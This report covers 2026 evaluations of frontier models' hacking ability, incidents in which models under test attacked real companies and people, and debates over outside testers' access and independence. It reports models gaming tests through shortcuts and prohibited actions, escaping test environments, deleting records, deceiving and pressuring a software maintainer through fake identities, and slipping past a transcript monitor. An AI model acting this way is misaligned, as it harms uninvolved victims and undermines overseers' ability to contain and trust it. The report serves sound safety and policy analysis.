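The UK government's AI Security Institute published its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute's main cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared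 with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The institute later tested a newer version of the model, with the results in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In December it published the first results from a much harder range, Zero Energy:

| Range | Model | Published in 2026 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 |
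| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary computer systems, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

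Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's partners had the stronger version from 7 April. The institute's first results therefore understated what that version could do.

Results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. The institute gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern in seven earlier models. Each time the testers multiplied the computing budget by a given factor, the models progressed by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails on a range might therefore get further with a larger budget.

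### Why cyber claims are easier to check

When the model reports a software flaw, a reviewer can run the program to see whether it fails as described. The developer can then fix the code and confirm that the failure no longer occurs. People with no connection to the AI company can do this without a laboratory, and the fix is often public.

Claims about biological ability are harder to confirm than claims about hacking, because nobody can safely make a weapon to find out whether a plan works. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models graded laboratory protocols on a ten-point scale, and the institute tried only selected protocols in a real laboratory. In cyber tests, testers can attack a copy of a program or a simulated network, although some tests in 2026 reached real systems.

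Anthropic is justified in keeping unfixed flaws secret, because publishing them would put the software's users at risk. In the meantime, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, a short code computed from the details. When Anthropic later releases those details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to confirm that they weren't written afterwards. Until then, outsiders can't check whether the flaw is real.

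Confirming that a flaw is real also doesn't show whether an attack would succeed against a defended company. In the ranges the AI Security Institute used for Mythos Preview, the model started with access to the network, nobody tried to stop it, and it wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. In July the institute noted that its ranges still had these limits.

Models can also get a high score without showing the skill the test is supposed to measure. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of cyber tests used shortcuts or prohibited actions. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157. The lower count is the better measure of the skill under test, but the higher count may be a better measure of the danger, since an attacker can use any flaw that works.

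### Did Anthropic overstate the danger?

Sceptics objected first to the evidence. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic had extrapolated its claim of thousands of severe flaws from 198 reviews. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* noted that the system card gave neither a count of new flaws nor a false-positive rate. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) criticised Anthropic for withholding details and asking the public to trust it.

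These were fair criticisms in the spring. Since then, outside firms have confirmed about 6,000 flaws found by Claude models, which largely answers the suspicion that the model was inventing flaws. The criticism of the severity ratings has held up better, since the maintainers gave lower ratings.

Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and made four false reports. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model worked better than earlier AI tools.

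Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Across 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, so people may have found more flaws because they searched more. A fair test would give an older model the same budget on the same software. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was than earlier models.

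Epoch AI was more confident about exploit development. It combined about 15 benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Some sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 was just as capable and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that these sceptics were often comparing GPT-5.5 with the earlier version of Mythos Preview, or using benchmarks too easy to separate the two models.

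The Frontier Model Forum disputes that the latest models are a sudden jump, citing a software engineering benchmark on which researchers had predicted scores well in advance. That benchmark doesn't measure exploit development, so it is weak evidence against Epoch AI's finding. The UK institute measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete reliably. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend, but the institute could not tell whether they marked a lasting change.

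In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The lack of an observed rise could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, or that restricting the model gave defenders time to prepare.

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used known weaknesses, often with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. These attacks show that AI models can make hacking faster and cheaper even if they lack the rare abilities that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

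### What later reports add

Anthropic described Mythos 5, released in June, as only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. On the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs and Mythos Preview in 29.2%, according to results Epoch AI collected.

The safeguards changed more than the scores did. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such models to the public. Eighteen days later, it released Fable 5 with new filters, which the capability tests don't assess. Anthropic's policy also has no cyber threshold, so readers don't know what result would make it withhold another model.

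OpenAI does have such thresholds, and rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. By June it had 15 internal ranges, up from the two it used for o3. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI counts a range as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. This is a sensible way to estimate what a persistent attacker could do, but a model that succeeds once scores the same as one that succeeds every time.

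Results on the UK institute's new range give some independent support for the Critical rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) says the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its designers did not deliberately leave a route open. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, although The Decoder reports that the model had nearly completed The Last Ones. The older range was therefore too easy to show how far the Astra models had advanced.

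Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. It also lists three limits: the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The results show what the model can do in those conditions, but not whether an ordinary customer could use it to break into a well-defended company.

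The institute's Zero Energy results so far cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't show how the latest Mythos models compare. The institute plans to test other companies' models too.

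## Cyber tests that reached real systems in 2026

Testing hacking in a simulated network is safe only if the model can't reach anything outside it. Within two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models under test had acted against real companies or people. All three had switched off the usual filters against hacking, as testers commonly do.

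| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 11–13 July (Hugging Face) | From April; a fourth case in January | 25–28 July |
| Discovery | 20 July | 24 July; fourth case in August | 28 July |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July; fourth case on 9 September | 4 August |

### Hugging Face and the missed warnings

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark also used to test Mythos Preview, and they attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers.

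OpenAI later said in a technical report that the models had taken credentials and a limited amount of internal data from Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also misused an account at a company that OpenAI did not name, and broken into a customer's application hosted on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI now describes the stronger model as a research prototype that it never meant to release. A rule that applied only to models awaiting release might therefore not have covered it.

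OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. Staff shut the system down, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the cyber tests two days later. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

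Another alert on 19 July started the investigation that uncovered the breach. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them after the attack.

OpenAI says, plausibly, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Under a new rule, it also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The rule may matter more than the monitoring, because people received the earlier alerts too but underestimated them.

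OpenAI's first account gave few details, and Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more. Forlini (2026) complained that by 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page report while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points. The later technical report filled most of the gaps in the timeline. When it appeared, OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents, and METR and Redwood Research had yet to publish their independent report on the models' behaviour.

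### What Anthropic found in its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), all three involved a test environment run by Irregular, the security company that, under its former name, had tested o3. The environment had internet access, although Anthropic had told the models that it did not.

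Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 put harmful software online, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

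Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The July account did not include a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, when it was collecting transcripts for METR to review and discovered a set that its search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

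Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also revised the company's explanation of the incidents. In July, Anthropic had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which appeared to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. The September post also reports that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which the July post had mentioned.

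Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. In July it withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations, which it did not name. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

### The institute's own incident

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. Agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people since 25 July. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

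In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also sent deceptive messages to other people. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that "the margin between failure and success was narrow" in several cases.

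AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of this access quickly enough as models improved. It had also relied on general security monitoring and had no monitoring designed for the test as it ran.

AISI disclosed the incident a week after discovering it and published a 35-page technical report. At that point, AISI was still checking older tests for similar behaviour and discussing the scope of an independent review with METR.

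The Hugging Face breach was probably not a stunt to show off powerful models, although some commentators suspected this of the incidents, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Hugging Face announced the breach before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. AISI also had little motive for a stunt, because it has no model to sell and its report is embarrassing mainly to AISI itself.

### Realistic tests and broken ones

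Internet access makes a cyber test more informative, because real attackers have it, but more dangerous. It can also spoil the results if the model finds the answers online.

Faulty tasks added to the danger in all three cases. In OpenAI's tests, the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. Two of Anthropic's first three incidents began after a model had trouble reaching its intended target.

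Testers already had a reason to remove unsolvable tasks, since failing one doesn't measure a model's ability, and they now have a safety reason too. But fixing the tasks would not be enough, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

Testers also can't count on a model to recognise real people and leave them alone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

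Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems, which checks transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the system to treat the environment as simulated. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. AISI (2026) rightly concluded in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

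### Who has to check the test environment

Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access, but the environment Irregular supplied had it. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Both could have checked the connection before the tests or read the records more carefully afterwards, and each could easily have assumed the other had done so.

Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a good way to get them done, but an outside tester can't leave containment to the developer, particularly when the tester builds the environment. Responsibility was divided differently in AISI's case, where the developers let AISI switch off their filters and AISI decided to allow internet access. Before a test starts, the developer and the tester need to agree who verifies the isolation, who watches the runs and can stop them, and who contacts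 any victims.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes practices the company has asked outside organisations to commit to when they test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. Testers should seal the environment off from the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model what it must not touch, and run live monitoring that ends a test if the model goes out of bounds.

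Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models until these practices were in place, and says it follows them too. It acknowledged that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The new practices are sensible, but they give Anthropic some control over how outsiders test its models. A tester who thinks a realistic result requires internet access now has to get the company's agreement.

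### Changes at AISI and OpenAI

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, reports that AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs its tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI then resumed most of its testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

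OpenAI switched off ExploitGym and stopped all work with the research model behind most of the attack. The company has restricted internet access across its research systems and is adding separate layers of isolation for risky tests. It is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations and building tools to shut tests down quickly.

In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which tells organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and warns them against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

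These changes make new cyber results harder to compare with old ones. A model tested without internet access may score lower than it would have under the earlier conditions, so model reports should state what access the model had.

### Should outsiders still run these tests?

Developers can cite the incidents as a reason to keep dangerous tests in-house. Each outside tester that receives a model without its filters adds another place where a mistake can hurt strangers. AISI has government backing and a security team, yet its agents went unnoticed for up to three days. A small non-profit would probably find containment harder. Developers could easily act on this argument in Britain because AISI has no legal power to demand access to models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

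The Hugging Face breach began during OpenAI's internal tests, so keeping outside testers away would not have prevented it. Outside scrutiny also exposed things that developers had missed. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth incident only because it was preparing transcripts for METR. The incidents are therefore a better argument for stricter security requirements for outside testers than for fewer outside tests.

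The case for shared incident reporting is stronger still. On 24 July, Anthropic learned that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. The next day, AISI's agents, most of them running the same model, began acting against real people. In its account, Anthropic says it notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but doesn't mention warning other testers. If AISI had received a warning on 24 July, it could have cut off internet access before its own incident began.

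AISI might not have acted on a warning, since it had continued testing with internet access after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. But that disclosure was about models escaping from a closed environment. A warning that Mythos 5 would attack real targets through an open connection would have been much more relevant to AISI's test.

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything immediately. Early accounts can be wrong, as Anthropic's was about the number and cause of its incidents. Details can expose victims or reveal unfixed software flaws. And if every admission brings bad publicity, companies may search their old tests less thoroughly. Outsiders probably would not have found Anthropic's incidents if the company had not looked for them.

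Most of these objections do not apply to a short confidential warning. A developer could tell everyone testing a model what the model had done and under which conditions, then publish a full account after contacting the victims and checking the facts. These warnings would be most useful if they also covered near misses, such as the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

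## Access, independence and company responses to outside findings

In November 2026, researchers at Harvard University's Belfer Center published a count of how AI companies had responded to outside findings. For 154 of 179 findings that suggested a significant risk (86%), they found no specific public response that the company linked to the finding.

### How the Belfer study counted responses

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers picked out 1,120 distinct findings and narrowed them down:

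| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set beforehand | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a qualifying company response | 25 |

The researchers set aside more than 900 findings at the first step, including any that were not adverse or did not concern a particular model or developer, so the 86% is not a share of everything outsiders reported.

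A response qualified only if the company published a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and said it was responding to that finding. The measure also had to be proportionate to the risk, which is a matter of judgement. Quiet fixes and general promises to improve did not count. The GPT-6.2 fix would therefore count only if OpenAI itself had publicly credited SecureBio.

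A missing record doesn't prove that a company did nothing. The company may have fixed the problem without saying so, replaced the model with a better protected one, or examined the finding and decided that it was wrong. The Belfer researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 154 findings without a record were quietly dealt with. If half were, 77 of the 179 findings, or 43%, would still be unaddressed.

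The study also relies on published reports, so it misses problems that a tester raised in private and the company fixed before anyone wrote about them. Companies may handle those cases best. The study misses private warnings that companies ignored, too.

If a company fixes a weakness but doesn't say so, customers can't tell whether it is still there, and other developers don't learn to look for it in their own models. Describing some fixes could help an attacker find a way around them, but a company can still say that it fixed a weakness reported by a named tester without explaining what the weakness was.

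Governments have put little pressure on companies to respond. The researchers found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

### What testers can rule out

Outside testers can report only the problems their access lets them find. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model, and time. It defines three levels that combine model access and information.

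| Level | Access to the model | Information | What a negative result helps rule out | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Sending prompts and reading the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Basic facts, such as a list of safeguards | Abilities that the tester's prompts would have revealed | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also retraining the model on the tester's own data and seeing some of its internal workings | Test methods, margins of error and the performance of filters | Also abilities that such retraining would bring out | A large gain in ability |
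| AL3 ("white-box") | Full access to internal workings and filters | Full internal test reports and transcripts | Also some hidden abilities that no prompt revealed | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Black-box access can be more useful than the name suggests, because it can include a helpful-only model or one with its filters switched off. SecureBio's unprotected version of GPT-6.2 Astra would count as black-box access. Testers can often use this access to show that a danger exists, but ruling one out is much harder because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

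Grey-box access lets testers see the probability the model gives to each possible next word or part of a word. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question 2% of the time. A tester who asks 20 times has about a two in three chance of never seeing the right answer, and may conclude that the model doesn't know it. A tester who can see the probabilities will notice the 2% at once. Seeing the probabilities helps less with long tasks, where success depends on hundreds of steps.

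Retraining matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, but Meta didn't retrain Code World Model when assessing it. White-box access goes further by letting testers alter a model's internal state while it runs, which can expose abilities the model never shows in its answers. This access gives the best evidence available, but it doesn't prove that an ability is absent.

Information from the developer helps an outside tester interpret results. If the tester gets a lower score than the developer did, the model may have refused some questions, or the developer may have used better tools. The developer's transcripts would show which. OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. This was somewhat useful, but METR could not use it to find out why the two sets of results agreed or whether both evaluations had missed something.

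Time also limits outside testing. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they must rely on existing tests and can't rerun the ones that fail. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, and SecureBio had about 15 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If testing takes longer, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version unlike the one the testers saw.

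Testers appear to be getting less time with new models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some report getting days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testing groups, and the developer limits the number of requests, so a group can use up its requests before its testing time ends.

### Why developers limit access

Security is the most serious reason to limit testers' access. A tester with a helpful-only model could use it to plan an attack, and one who has studied the filters knows their weak points. The token probabilities that help testers can also reveal a model's size and design, and white-box access might let someone reconstruct parts of the model. People who test for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, even unintentionally.

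Charnock and colleagues reply that testers can use most kinds of deep access while the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can also log what testers do, give them accounts that expire, or have them work in its offices. These measures protect well against theft, but less well against testers who misuse their access or tests that get out of control, as several did in 2026. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, worked with 39 experts, including some from AI companies, on a matrix that sets out the risks of each type of access. Matching protections to the type of access makes more sense than treating every outside tester as equally dangerous.

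Giving outsiders access also takes staff time and can delay a release. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would reduce the work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers also worry about embarrassment and legal trouble if outsiders come across misconduct. This worry deserves less sympathy, because outside checks are partly meant to expose problems the company would rather keep quiet. It is still reasonable to agree beforehand on how to handle confidential material.

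In an embedded assessment, evaluators get roughly the access of an employee, usually in the developer's offices. METR did the first one, over three weeks at Anthropic. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, but they could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material to read in the time available, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

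By September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic had promised a continuing arrangement. These commitments undercut the argument that deep access is too dangerous to give anyone, although the companies have yet to show how much the evaluators will be able to see.

### How far to trust the tests

Developers also have doubts about the testers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testers get short testing periods and limited access because they depend on the companies' goodwill. Both may be right. Some tests are weak because their methods are weak, but a group that gets four days and a slow connection has little chance to show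 what it could do.

The cost of testing is also a problem. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark, built on serious flaws that nobody had published. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include hostile governments.

A model's results can also vary widely depending on which successes testers count. In its review of GPT-5.4, METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Staff then found that it had used shortcuts on some tasks, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses this case to argue that reports should explain which successes testers excluded and why.

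The playbook also calls for reports to include the cost per success, where testers can measure it. If a model completes an attack in one of 20 attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker pays about $1,000 per success. Readers who see only the 5% success rate might think the danger is small.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading an AI safety test like any other scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurements support. Many disputes over company reports are about the second question, and both questions apply to outside findings too.

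Governments are trying to agree on some testing methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, has written its first guide for outside testers (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide does not cover tests of safeguards or of AI agents. This is a large gap because release decisions depend on filters and the most worrying hacking results come from agents.

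The science of testing these models is immature, so a company can fairly dispute an outside finding. But that doesn't justify ignoring the finding without explanation, especially if the company's own tests have the same weaknesses.

### Who pays and who has a say

The term "third-party" can obscure how independent a tester is. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes testing by the developer, by a contractor, and by people independent of the developer. Many outside tests in model reports are closer to contract work than to independent testing.

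*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them. The developers ran 68% themselves. The same few outside groups appear in several companies' cards, and in some cases a developer funds a group that helps test its models. The outside groups' other funding comes largely from a small number of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, so a decision by one large funder could affect several testers at once. The count covers only what companies and funders disclose.

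Testers that take no money from developers are more independent, but they can still lose access after an unwelcome report. Chan told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side."

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, by a writer at the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation groups are not independent of AI companies and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from those companies. The second charge has some merit. If a company may release a model unless outsiders show that it is dangerous, a short test with poor access helps the company. But this is a reason to treat weak negative results as inconclusive and to make the company prove its case. Without outside tests, the public would have even less evidence to challenge the company.

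In 2026, models under test attacked real systems. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, that nobody outside the AI companies could have discovered or verified what had happened. That is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, although it did not know that the attacker was a model under test.

Several proposals try to change these arrangements, and they leave the developer with different amounts of control:

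| Proposal | Who pays | Who picks the tester | Who may publish | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 standard, as SecureBio applies it | Sometimes the developer; the tester discloses the funding | The developer, by granting access | The tester | No rule for the developer |
| Frontier AI auditing | Unsettled; the proposal seeks alternatives to payment by the audited company | The company, under terms that stop it shopping for a lenient auditor | The auditor and the company, in summarised or redacted form | The company's board and executives receive the full report |
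| Frontier Model Forum's account | No rule | The developer | No rule | No rule |
| OpenAI's playbook | No rule | No rule | No rule, but a list of what reports should contain | No rule |
| Pooled fund | AI companies together | The fund | Left to future standards | Left to future standards |

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. SecureBio, which helped write it, never accepts payment that depends on the result and sometimes takes no payment. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results. If SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the omission affects the conclusions.

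SecureBio also keeps some test questions to itself and gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't train a model to pass. It says it publishes its own account alongside the company's so that its findings aren't taken out of context. Its summary on GPT-6.2 Astra came out after the company's account, which departs from this practice if "alongside" means at the same time.

These are good rules for a tester, but they can't make a developer grant access. How well they work also depends partly on how the developer handles the tests. For example, a company that stored the questions could study them later. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Anthropic says it uses settings that keep no data from outside evaluations.

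Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors examine the whole company as well as its models. Auditors would check the company's claims against internal records and staff interviews. This check might have shown that Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second relies less on the company's word. The top two are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

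Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the US board that supervises the auditors of public companies. It could take away an auditor's accreditation, which would help against auditors who go easy on their clients. But the body would take time to set up, and the companies are releasing new models every few months.

The Frontier Model Forum describes its member companies' practices but sets no binding rules. Developers decide when to involve outsiders, and how deeply, based on what they think is useful. OpenAI, for example, uses independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by specialists. This flexibility lets a company spend more effort on riskier models, but also lets it choose a narrow review for the model that most needs a broad one.

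Of these documents, OpenAI's playbook is the most useful on how to run and report a test but the least useful on independence. OpenAI shares advice on getting the best performance from its models and asks testers to try at least one run with Codex, its own tool for coding agents. This helps as long as testers remain free to use something better. But the playbook doesn't cover who chooses the testers, who pays them or what OpenAI must do with their findings.

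Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, most directly address who pays the testers. They cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Under their plan, each leading AI company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels, into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the testers and pay them. Testers would also rotate between companies so that none became too close to one client.

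The smallest of those contributions would pay for about five laboratory trials like Active Site's, so money need not be the obstacle. The plan's weak point is that companies would join voluntarily. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, which belongs to the developers, to start the fund. A company that disliked the fund's choice of tester could stop paying or refuse access. The plan includes sanctions for retaliation, but someone outside the industry would have to enforce them.

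The people making the proposals have interests of their own. Casper, who led the Belfer study, also co-wrote the access taxonomy, the paper on embedded assessments and the auditing proposal. The auditing proposal also has co-authors at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models and could gain work from it. Developers wrote the documents that leave them the most freedom. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but several papers by overlapping groups are not separate endorsements.

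### A duty to respond

None of the five proposals in the table clearly requires a company to respond publicly to a finding. The Belfer researchers examined this gap by comparing AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest how this could work for embedded assessments. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and list any earlier recommendations the company had not yet addressed. The company would make a senior employee responsible for its response, publish which recommendations it planned to adopt, and report on its progress. Serious unsolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government body if they were still not solved. The paper is mainly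 about how companies use AI internally, but the same procedure would suit misuse findings.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds a second test. The company would send the tester and an oversight body a record of what it changed and why. The tester would then check whether the change worked and whether it broke anything related. The company and the oversight body would see the full findings. A business that uses the model would see the results relevant to its system, and lessons from many evaluations would circulate without company names.

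The GPT-6.2 fix showed that checking for related problems is particularly important for refusals. The tester should therefore keep some of the second test secret, as SecureBio does with some of its questions.

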